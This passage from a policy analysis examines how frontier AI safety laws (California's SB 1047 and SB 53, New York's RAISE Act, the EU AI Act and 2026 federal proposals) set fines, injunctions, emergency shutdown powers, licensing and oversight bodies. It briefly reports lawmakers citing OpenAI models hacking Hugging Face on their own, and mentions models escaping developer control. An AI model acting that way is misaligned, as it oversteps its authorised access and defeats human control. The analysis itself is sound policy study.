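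Anthropic was right. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the June 20 version of the bill was still in print on July 1, and the next one appeared on July 3. The June version let a court award "preventive relief," such as an injunction, only in response to harm or an imminent risk. But that limit applied only to the paragraph on preventive relief, and the 10 and 30 percent fines were in a separate paragraph. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had read an earlier draft much the same way. Its June 18 analysis listed the remedies available only after harm or when risk was imminent, then added the fines without that condition.

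The July 3 version likewise put no such condition on the fines. Even the conditions for an injunction could be met by much less than a catastrophe. Wiener may have been thinking of damages, since his letter compared the bill with ordinary injury law, but his sentence covered every suit by the attorney general. His claim was also wrong for the amended bill, because an imminent risk would have been enough for a fine.

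In its August reply, Andreessen Horowitz correctly cited the percentage fines as new liability, but it exaggerated when it wrote that the attorney general could "impose" them and order a model shut down. Under the bill, the attorney general had to persuade a judge to do either.

### How a court might read "imminent risk"

SB 1047 defined critical harm at length but not imminent risk. If the bill had become law, the first developer fined without any injury having occurred would have had good reason to dispute what "imminent risk" meant. A drafter who copies the phrase today would invite the same dispute.

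Courts have read "imminent" in different ways. In *In re Christian S.*, a 1994 case about self-defense, the California Supreme Court treated an imminent danger as one that a person must deal with instantly, and held that fear of future harm isn't enough, however likely the harm is. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western*, a 1996 case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court required a present threat but accepted that its effects might come later. Neither decision concerned AI or would have settled what the word meant in SB 1047.

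Suppose a developer releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under the self-defense reading, the attorney general would probably need evidence that somebody was preparing to use the model. Under the contamination reading, the threat exists as soon as the model is available, even if an attack is a year away. The contamination reading fits an AI safety law better, because by the time the state knows of a particular attacker, it is too late for a fine to prevent much.

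The text of SB 1047 supports both sides. The bill directed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the wider reading, and "imminent risk" could mean that the risk, rather than the harm, has to be present. But the bill banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A defense lawyer would argue that the legislature chose a different adjective for fines because it wanted a stricter test, and that "imminent" would be redundant if every unreasonable risk were also imminent.

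The word "constitute" is another difficulty for the state, because it required the violation itself to be the risk. Releasing a model the developer knows is dangerous fits that description. Skipping a test fits it poorly, because the danger comes from the model and the omission only leaves it undiscovered. Failing to publish a framework would almost never qualify.

The trigger was broader than Anthropic's proposal in one way. Anthropic had asked for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety," and the legislature left out "catastrophic," so a model about to cause modest harm could have met the condition.

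The same bill used a clearer phrase elsewhere, defining a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm." A law could fine breaches that do this. The attorney general would still need technical evidence but wouldn't have to prove that the harm was imminent. Better still, the law could fine a developer simply for failing to run a required test, and let the degree of risk affect only the size of the fine. The developer then couldn't use its own ignorance of the risk as a defense.

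### The fines in the newer laws

California's SB 53 brought back fines for breaches that have hurt no one, though the fines are much lower. The attorney general enforces the act, as in SB 1047. A large developer may owe a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the act prohibits, fails to report an incident or doesn't comply with its own framework. The attorney general must prove one of these but doesn't have to show injury or imminent risk. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

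A company that skipped the bioweapon test would probably have escaped a fine under the final SB 1047, but SB 53 clearly allows one if the company's framework promises the test. SB 53 protects most of what Anthropic wanted to protect in 2024, since the company still writes the framework.

"Large" here means that the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the act, such as publishing a report when they release a new model, but this penalty clause doesn't apply to them. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't reliably show which models are dangerous. A startup could spend $1 billion on training, earn $400 million a year and face no fine under the clause.

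The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and didn't require harm. SB 1047's percentages give the same amounts for a $100 million training run. The chapter amendment cut RAISE's maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act has a separate fine that grows each day a large developer fails to make a required filing with the new state office.

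Illinois's SB 315 matters for deterrence mainly because its yearly audits should make the state much more likely to learn of a breach.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many tasks) up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to find any harm. It can also fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. These powers took effect in August 2026.

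The two European limits are equal at €500 million in turnover, where 3 percent is €15 million. Ignoring the exchange rate, a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold therefore faces a maximum fine about 15 times as large in Europe as under SB 53. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the European maximum is €300 million, while California's is still $1 million.

### Whether the fines are large enough

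A fine has to cost a company more than the breach is worth to it, but it doesn't have to hurt the company's finances, so comparing the fine with revenue can mislead. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, or about 17 and a half hours' worth. For a company that takes in $10 billion, it is less than an hour's worth. The fine can still be large enough in both cases if the breach is worth less than $1 million.

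Publishing a document or reporting an incident is usually cheap. If a company would save $200,000 by not preparing a required report, a $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53, deters it as long as the chance of paying is above 20 percent. That maximum may well be adequate for duties like these, which make up much of the law. But a company has far more to gain from not reporting an incident if it expects the report to scare off customers.

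Safety tests can be much more expensive if they delay a launch. Suppose the bioweapon test takes ten days and each day of delay costs the company $2 million in profit. Skipping the test would then save $20 million. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to make skipping the test unprofitable. The figures for SB 1047 use the July trigger, and those for Europe use an exchange rate of one dollar per euro.

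| Law | Maximum for a first breach | Chance of paying needed to deter | Maximum for a repeat | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Cannot deter | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | Cannot deter | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| RAISE Act as first passed | $10 million | Cannot deter | $30 million | 67 percent |
| SB 1047, $100 million training run | $10 million | Cannot deter | $30 million | 67 percent |
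| SB 1047, $500 million training run | $50 million | 40 percent | $150 million | 13 percent |
| EU AI Act, €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 7 percent | €300 million | 7 percent |

Even if it were certain to be fined under SB 53, this company would come out $19 million ahead. The original New York fines and SB 1047's fine on a $100 million run would also have been too small to deter a first breach. SB 1047's percentages would produce a fine large enough to deter this company only on the more expensive run. Even that fine, $50 million, would have been slightly less than the $55 million gain in the earlier example.

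These are maximum fines, and courts often award less. But a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and legal bills, and a proven breach can count against the company in court if its model later injures someone. The final version of SB 1047 would have made this last effect explicit by requiring courts to consider how faithfully a developer had followed its own framework when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. These consequences could persuade a company that depends on cautious business customers to run the test. They are less likely to persuade a company in a close race, where rivals gain from every day of its delay.

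The trigger for a fine can matter as much as its amount. Suppose the state has an even chance of discovering a skipped test and the training run cost $500 million. Under the July text, the attorney general might win nine such cases in ten, so the company would expect to pay 45 percent of $50 million, or $22.5 million, and would run the test. If the August trigger meant winning only one case in ten, the expected fine would be $2.5 million and the company would skip the test. The success rates are invented, but the legislature could have removed most of the deterrent without changing the size of the fine.

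If audits raise the chance of discovering a breach from 20 to 80 percent, they increase the expected fine as much as quadrupling the fine itself would. Illinois's audits could therefore be more valuable than a moderate increase in penalties. But better detection can't make up for a low maximum fine, because even if every breach were discovered, a $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh a $20 million gain.

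A cap "per violation" may limit fines less than it appears to. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for one skipped test would be $1 million if a court counted the skipped test as one violation, but $10 million after ten days if it counted each day the company offered the untested model. A drafter should define what counts as one violation in the text rather than leave a tenfold difference to litigation.

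Setting the maximum fine as a percentage avoids having to guess the right dollar amount for an industry whose spending changes so quickly, but the size of the fine then depends on what the percentage is taken from. A percentage of the computing cost of training allows a substantial fine against a startup that has spent heavily on a model but has few sales. If the startup spent $500 million on computing and has $100 million in revenue, 10 percent of computing cost is $50 million, while 3 percent of revenue is only $3 million. For an established company with the same computing cost and $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent of revenue is $300 million, six times the fine based on computing cost. Computing cost is also a poor measure of what a company gains from launching early. Setting the maximum at the higher of the two amounts would allow a substantial fine against either company.

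Large fines have a drawback when the duty is vague. A company that can't tell whether its testing is adequate may spend heavily on things that look good in court, or avoid writing down its doubts. When the duty is to run a named test before launch, the company can avoid the fine by running it, so a high maximum does much less damage. Fines in the tens or hundreds of millions are therefore easiest to justify for clear breaches of a company's own framework. Disputes over whether a framework was good enough call for much smaller fines, at least while experts disagree about what works.

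New York's daily fine for missing filings would suit skipped tests even better, because the gain from launching early also grows by the day. If the company makes an extra $2 million for each day it sells the untested model, and has an even chance of being fined, a fine of more than $4 million a day would on average exceed that gain, however long the test would have taken. A daily fine would also give the company a reason to run the test after launch, which a single fixed fine would not.

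## Powers to stop a model before it does harm

A developer fined $1 million a day can keep selling an untested model as long as the sales bring in more. A court order to withdraw the model removes that option, because a company that refuses is in contempt of court, and the judge can raise the fines until it obeys or jail the people responsible. To get the order, the state also doesn't have to work out what the breach was worth.

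However, a mistaken order does more damage than a mistaken fine. A fine moves money from a company to the state, while an order to withdraw a harmless model also takes it away from everyone who was using it. Let p be the chance that the model would cause a disaster while the order lasts, H the harm, D the daily cost of doing without the model, and t the number of days. If the order would prevent the disaster, it is worth making when

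p · H > D · t

Suppose doing without the model costs $2 million a day, as in the earlier example of a delayed launch. A 45-day stop then costs $90 million. That is worth paying to prevent a $50 billion disaster if the chance of the disaster is above 0.18 percent, or to prevent a $1 billion disaster if the chance is above 9 percent.

Stopping a widely used model costs far more. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day. If revenue is a rough guide to what its customers would lose, a 45-day stop would cost them about $1.2 billion, more than the damage from a $1 billion disaster. These figures leave out deaths, which are the main reason for these laws. Still, drafters should allow partial orders, because blocking a model's answers about pathogens costs very little compared with switching the model off.

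The powers to stop a model in the 2026 federal bills are all proposals. The European Commission's power to restrict models is law, as are the US export controls that the Trump administration used against two models in June.

### An injunction against a continuing breach

An injunction is usually the mildest of these powers, because a judge can lift it once the company complies. The July text of SB 1047 named full shutdown and deletion of a model among the orders a court could make. When the legislature moved the condition of harm or imminent risk from injunctions to fines in August, it also removed this list, and left only "injunctive or declaratory relief." (Declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires.)

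A judge with a general power to grant injunctions can order a shutdown if nothing less would end the violation, so the shorter clause was less mild than it looked. Because the condition was gone, the attorney general could also have asked for an injunction against any breach. The amendments therefore made injunctions available in more cases, even though they narrowed the fines. Anthropic objected in its August letter that the state could still enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

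Anthropic read the text correctly. How useful the power was depends on the test California judges apply. They normally weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided, and a private plaintiff has to show a threat of irreparable injury. The state has an easier task under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 California Supreme Court case about a hazardous waste site. When a government sues under a law that itself provides for injunctions and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the two harms.

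SB 1047 provided for injunctions, so the state could probably have relied on this presumption. That makes the final clause stronger than Calvin's summary of the amendments suggests. For the skipped bioweapon test, the attorney general would have had to show that the framework promised the test and that the company hadn't run it, but not that the model was dangerous. The natural injunction would bar the company from offering the model until it had run the test, which takes ten days and costs the company $20 million.

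Anthropic's worry is much more reasonable where the duty is vague. Suppose the attorney general argued that a company's framework didn't amount to reasonable care and asked a judge to keep its model off the market until the company rewrote the framework. The judge would have to form a view on an unsettled technical question within a few weeks. A drafter could allow injunctions freely when a company has skipped a specific required step, but require evidence of serious risk before a court stops a model because its framework is inadequate.

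Courts can move quickly. A California judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and must then hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. Private plaintiffs who obtain an injunction have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if it was wrongly granted. The state is exempt, so a company wrongly stopped at the state's request bears the loss itself.

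A company that deletes a $100 million model under a mistaken order can't get it back, and locking up the weights would protect the public almost as well. Deletion may also be delayed, because in California an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something new, but not an order to refrain from something. A drafter who wants speed would do better to ask for a ban on using the model while the case continues.

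SB 53 provides for fines but has no general injunction clause. The attorney general could try suing under the state's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. A developer would probably reply that the legislature meant fines to be the only remedy, an argument that one more sentence in the statute would have prevented.

### An emergency order on proof of imminent danger

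An injunction normally requires a breach, but a developer may follow every rule and still learn that somebody is using its model to plan an attack. Emergency powers are for that situation, so they depend on the danger rather than the company's conduct.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills as of early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, set out its emergency power in detail. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, and a House bill introduced in July would give the power to stop a model to the Department of Homeland Security.

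| Proposal | Who can stop a model in an emergency | What has to be shown | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Draft shown to lawmakers |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending risk of harm above the same thresholds | Since revised |
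| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A "serious and immediate danger," in a sponsor's words | Discussion draft |
| Homeland Security bill | The Department of Homeland Security | An emergency involving a system capable of "catastrophic harm" | Introduced in July |

The procedure in the July FRONTIER Act is worth copying in part. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding.

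Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful disobedience would be a crime.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also tried to define imminence, which SB 1047 never did. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the thresholds. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the harm may be a year away. That is close to the wide reading of "imminent" in the contaminated land case. A developer would object that this reading makes nearly every catastrophic risk imminent, since a risk that is neither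 present nor impending is hardly a risk. A better definition would depend on whether the harm might happen before ordinary procedures could prevent it.

Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers but would have a judge decide whether to suspend a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft using Politico's reporting of the confidential text. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

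Safety advocates criticized the draft. Calvin, by now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry." Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill put into effect "sensible policies" the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough." By Stanciuc's account, that promise didn't cover the court requirement.

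Hashim's comparison with today's law seems right, because the draft would take away powers that federal officials now have. But the July FRONTIER Act also had an exclusivity clause, which would have made its emergency section the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft keeps a model available while the facts are in dispute, until the government persuades a judge, whereas the July bill lets the secretary stop it first for a limited time. The secretary then has to justify the order if the company asks for a hearing.

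Going to court first need not take long, because under the ordinary federal rules a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, and it can last 14 days. Evidence is the bigger obstacle, since the government would have to prove an imminent risk using test results that the company holds. If a model could cause a $50 billion disaster, a chance of a few percent or less is enough to justify stopping it, so a court that requires convincing proof will refuse many orders it should grant.

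By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei's June essay presented as a model, can act without asking a court first. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 by its own emergency order. The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that an administration may abuse such a power, for example to punish a company it dislikes. Prompt review after the order deals with most of that risk. If the first order turned out to be wrong, a 14-day order would also stop the model for less than a third as long as a 45-day one.

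An emergency order is of little use if the company has no quick way to carry it out. The Homeland Security bill, sponsored by California Democrat Ted Lieu, addresses this by requiring companies to be able to shut their models down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* adds that lawmakers cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face on their own. SB 1047 also required developers to build in a shutdown capability.

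### A ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model

A statutory ban applies before any official has noticed a problem. The developer first decides whether the ban applies to its model, and a court reviews that decision only if the state sues. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could seek an injunction as well as a fine.

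New York's chapter amendment replaced the ban with California's approach, which requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Part of the ban can survive if a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some level of danger, because the company can then be fined for releasing one. But each company decides how strict to make that promise, and a company that makes none can release a model it knows to be dangerous without breaching its framework.

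A ban immediately stops companies that intend to obey the law, but stopping the others takes time because the attorney general has to learn of the release, sue, and prove that the risk was unreasonable. A cautious company may also hold back a useful model because it fears how a court would judge the release after an accident, while a careless one may convince itself that any risk is reasonable.

How the law defines an unacceptable risk largely determines which models it can stop. The U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't contain a ban, but a drafter might borrow its standard for outside evaluators. Under that standard, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a literal calculation, a model that brings $10 billion in benefits and has a 10 percent chance of causing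 $50 billion of harm would pass, because the expected harm is $5 billion.

A model can pass this test even if the company could have removed most of the danger cheaply. In the worked example, a $100 million precaution reduced expected harm by $450 million. A company that skipped it would have been careless by any ordinary standard, but the test would still allow the release if the benefits were large enough. A ban should therefore depend on whether the developer left out a precaution that was worth its cost. It could also limit the remaining risk of disasters so large that no benefit to customers would excuse them.

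### Approval before release

Under a ban, a developer may release a model unless the law forbids it, while under a licensing system the developer has to wait for permission. Licensing therefore shifts the burden of proof to the company. When an agency is slow or short of staff, officials who only have a power to block releases may fail to stop a dangerous model, whereas officials who must approve each release may delay a safe one.

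Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce such a system for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues say it would require approval before release and rely on independent organizations to verify the models. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on December 3. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan had published a summary on November 19, with the full text to follow.

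Requiring approval costs money even when every model is safe. If a review takes 30 days and each day of delay costs $2 million, the review adds $60 million to the cost of a release. That is worthwhile if at least one release in about 830 would cause a $50 billion disaster and the review would catch it. Nobody knows the true rate. Catching the dangerous release would also be hard because, as Weil points out, engineers don't know how to show that an arbitrarily capable system is safe. A mistaken approval could make things worse if the company relied on it in court, so a licensing law should state that approval is no defense against a claim for damages.

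The case for requiring approval is strongest when a company wants to publish a model's weights, because neither a court nor an agency can recall them once other people have downloaded them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, so an emergency order is a much better substitute for approval there. A law could require approval for publishing weights and only notice for releasing a model on the company's servers, although an attacker can still get the help they want during a short period of access.

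The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further than a licensing system in some ways. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

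The draft's weak point is its timetable. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the act in January 2027. The sponsors present the federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An earlier Senate draft also included a power to block releases but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

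California may use its freedom to go further. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in December that lawmakers there want to place independent safety auditors inside the leading companies, though this too is only a proposal. Auditors on site could discover a skipped test within days, but someone needs the legal power to act on what they find, because the $1 million fine in SB 53 would not keep a profitable model off the market.

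### Restricting access to a market

Before any of these bills existed, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the idea met resistance from the tech industry and inside the White House. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 instead set up a voluntary framework and stated that nothing in the order authorized "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes that clause as the most important in the order. An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required approval unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

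Later in June the administration used a statute to apply export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the Center for American Progress says forced the company to remove them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a ban can easily cut off Americans too, because a company that can't tell which users are foreign may have to block everyone. By the end of the month, OpenAI was apparently limiting its GPT 5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

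Both the Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation call the result de facto licensing. The episode shows that the federal government can already stop a model very quickly. It is also a good argument for a proper statute, because export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals and are poorly suited to a model that might help an American build a weapon. Companies also need to know how to avoid a ban. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

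Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article uses the word "request," but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026.

The Commission can restrict a model where this is "necessary and appropriate," without having to prove harm or even an imminent danger. This condition is much looser than any in the American emergency proposals. The Commission can evaluate the model first, and it can also hold talks with the provider and make any resulting promises binding. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. A company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the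 decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

If the Commission wrongly keeps a model off the European market, Europeans lose a useful model that the rest of the world keeps, and the company loses its European sales. Even a correct decision may give incomplete protection, because a person outside Europe can use the same model to attack a target inside. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. The July FRONTIER Act explicitly covered internal use, which matters if a model might escape its developer's control or break into other companies' systems before anyone has decided to sell it.

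## Choosing which public body oversees compliance

Before any court can fine a company for skipping its bioweapon test, somebody in government has to notice that the test is missing. That depends on which office gets the company's reports, what its staff can understand and whom they can tell. Debates about this tend to become debates for or against "a new AI agency," which is unhelpful, because oversight consists of several jobs and a law can give them to different bodies:

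- receiving reports of incidents and risks
- updating the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers
- issuing guidance, which developers may ignore
- making binding rules, which they may not
- setting standards for the private auditors who check developers
- investigating, which includes demanding documents
- suing, or imposing a fine directly

Different oversight duties require different staff. A small team can receive reports if the inbox is secure and monitored day and night. Setting standards for auditors requires people who have run audit tests themselves, and suing requires trial lawyers. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Developers can ignore bad guidance, but a bad binding rule makes all of them repeat the same error, and a badly chosen threshold can exempt a dangerous model from the law entirely.

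Drafters easily forget to give the oversight body power to investigate. California's attorney general can subpoena a company's records before suing, under a general power that heads of state departments have. An office that only receives reports may have to trust the company about anything they leave out, so the statute should let the office demand the test results behind the reports.

### What the jobs require

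Engineers are the hardest staff for an oversight body to hire. In 2025 the federal government's general pay scale stopped at $195,200, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. The United States has one public body with experience of testing frontier models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It works with some developers voluntarily, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts its funding at $15 million. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 37 specialists for a year and leave almost nothing for computing.

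The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would authorize $100 million a year for such a center, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). On the same assumption, that would pay for 250 people if Congress appropriated the money. Few states are likely to match that budget, so most should probably hire a few engineers who can read a developer's test results critically and leave most of the testing to others.

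Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, so a governor who is friendly with an AI company can't fire them. But they are politicians, and suing a famous company is good publicity. The head of an ordinary agency has less reason to seek headlines but can be fired for annoying the governor, just as a Secretary of Commerce can be for annoying the president. Fixed terms help protect agency heads from being fired for this reason.

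Independence from the industry is harder to arrange, because nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked for a developer or may want to. Of the eighteen people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. A law could bar officials from handling cases about a former employer and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they have overseen. The waiting period would make hiring even harder, so it should probably apply only to senior staff.

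The office will also hold sensitive information that people may want to steal. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers in New York must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that these models are often more advanced than the public ones and sometimes run with fewer safeguards. Anyone who broke into the office's records could read about the weak points of every large developer.

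The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* text therefore requires the office to restrict access to the summaries and exempts them from the state's public records law. The exemption mistakenly refers to assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, which deals with safety frameworks, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A judge would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it, but anyone who copies it should correct the section number.

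The need for secrecy is also an argument for federal oversight. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing and its own experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This argument is convincing for biological tests, where the examiner may need to know things that would be dangerous to publish. It doesn't apply to checking whether a company put its framework on its website, which a state can do.

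A levy on developers is a steadier source of money than a yearly budget, which can shrink when legislators lose interest. New York charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering its act, but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Shares proportional to revenue would be fairer than equal shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split that equally, each would pay $1.25 million, which is 0.25 percent of revenue for a company at the act's $500 million threshold and about 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion.

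ControlAI, a group that campaigns for federal licensing of AI developers, also wants the regulator to be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, like the Food and Drug Administration. Charging for each application would give the regulator a reason to please applicants so that they return. A yearly levy weakens that incentive because companies owe it whether or not they like the regulator's decisions.

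For incident reports, speed matters more than expertise. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a 24-hour warning center and already works with police, hospitals and cybersecurity teams. That is a good reason to send urgent reports there, even though the office has never supervised technology companies. Rule-making is slow almost anywhere. An ordinary California regulation needs at least 45 days of public comment, followed by a legal review of up to 30 working days, so the statute itself should include any duty that matters in an emergency.

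### Whether the rule-maker should also prosecute

An office that writes rules, investigates breaches and imposes fines can act quickly because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else that a breach matters. But it can also stretch a vague rule to cover whatever it finds. If a separate prosecutor brings the case, a second group of lawyers and then a judge have to agree that the company broke the rule.

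This protection for companies reduces deterrence, because an extra decision-maker who can drop cases always lowers the chance of a fine. To use invented percentages, suppose an oversight office notices 80 percent of skipped tests, thinks 75 percent of those are worth pursuing, and wins 90 percent of the cases. If the office can act alone, a company that skips a test has a 54 percent chance of paying a fine. If the office has to refer cases to an attorney general who takes up half of them, the chance falls to 27 percent. The fine needed to deter a breach worth $20 million to the company then rises from about $37 million to about $74 million.

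That seems worthwhile when the duty is vague, as with "reasonable care," but wasteful when the only question is whether a form arrived on time. New York's law gets this division roughly right. Its new office can itself penalize a developer, after notice and a hearing, for a missing or false registration statement or an unpaid levy. For anything more serious, the attorney general has to sue.

New York's weak point is that the office has to review developers' incident reports but only has to "consider" passing them to the attorney general. A better clause would require the office to refer any apparent breach within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, and to attach its technical opinion.

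The European Commission combines all of these roles for general-purpose models. The EU's courts provide the check instead, since they can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines.

### The Frontier Model Division

SB 1047 originally gave nearly all oversight duties to one office, the Frontier Model Division, initially placed in the Department of Technology. According to an April 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the division would have reviewed developers' certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations, published anonymized incident reports and accredited outside assessors. It would also have run confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law, and drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model. The division could not sue, because every version of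 the bill left that to the attorney general.

The division's greatest power at this stage would have been its guidance. A developer that couldn't show its model lacked hazardous capabilities had to implement all "covered guidance," which included the division's own. In effect, an office inside the state's information technology department could have written binding rules for the most advanced models. By July, developers only had to consider the guidance.

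The June amendments moved the division from the Department of Technology to its parent, the Government Operations Agency. They also let the governor appoint, subject to Senate confirmation, three of the five members of the new Board of Frontier Models, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one of the other two. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the division would also have charged fees to cover its costs and described the kinds of AI incident likely to amount to a state of emergency.

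The division could adjust the computing thresholds, but this power was limited because a model also had to be above the $100 million floor, which the division couldn't change. This supports a criticism, reported in Carnegie Endowment (2025), that the bill risked becoming obsolete because nobody could add measures other than the existing ones, so it might miss smaller models that had become dangerous through more efficient training.

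Suppose computing became cheap enough for 10^26 operations to cost $50 million. The bill would then have covered only training runs of more than 2 × 10^26 operations, because smaller ones would cost less than $100 million. As prices fell, the division could have narrowed the law's reach but not widened it, because lowering the computing threshold would not have brought any models back under the law.

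The August amendments abolished the division and, as Calvin explains, moved three of its duties to the Government Operations Agency: changing the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The rules for auditors became binding, whereas the division would only have issued guidance, so the state gained some power over auditors. Developers would send their filings to the attorney general.

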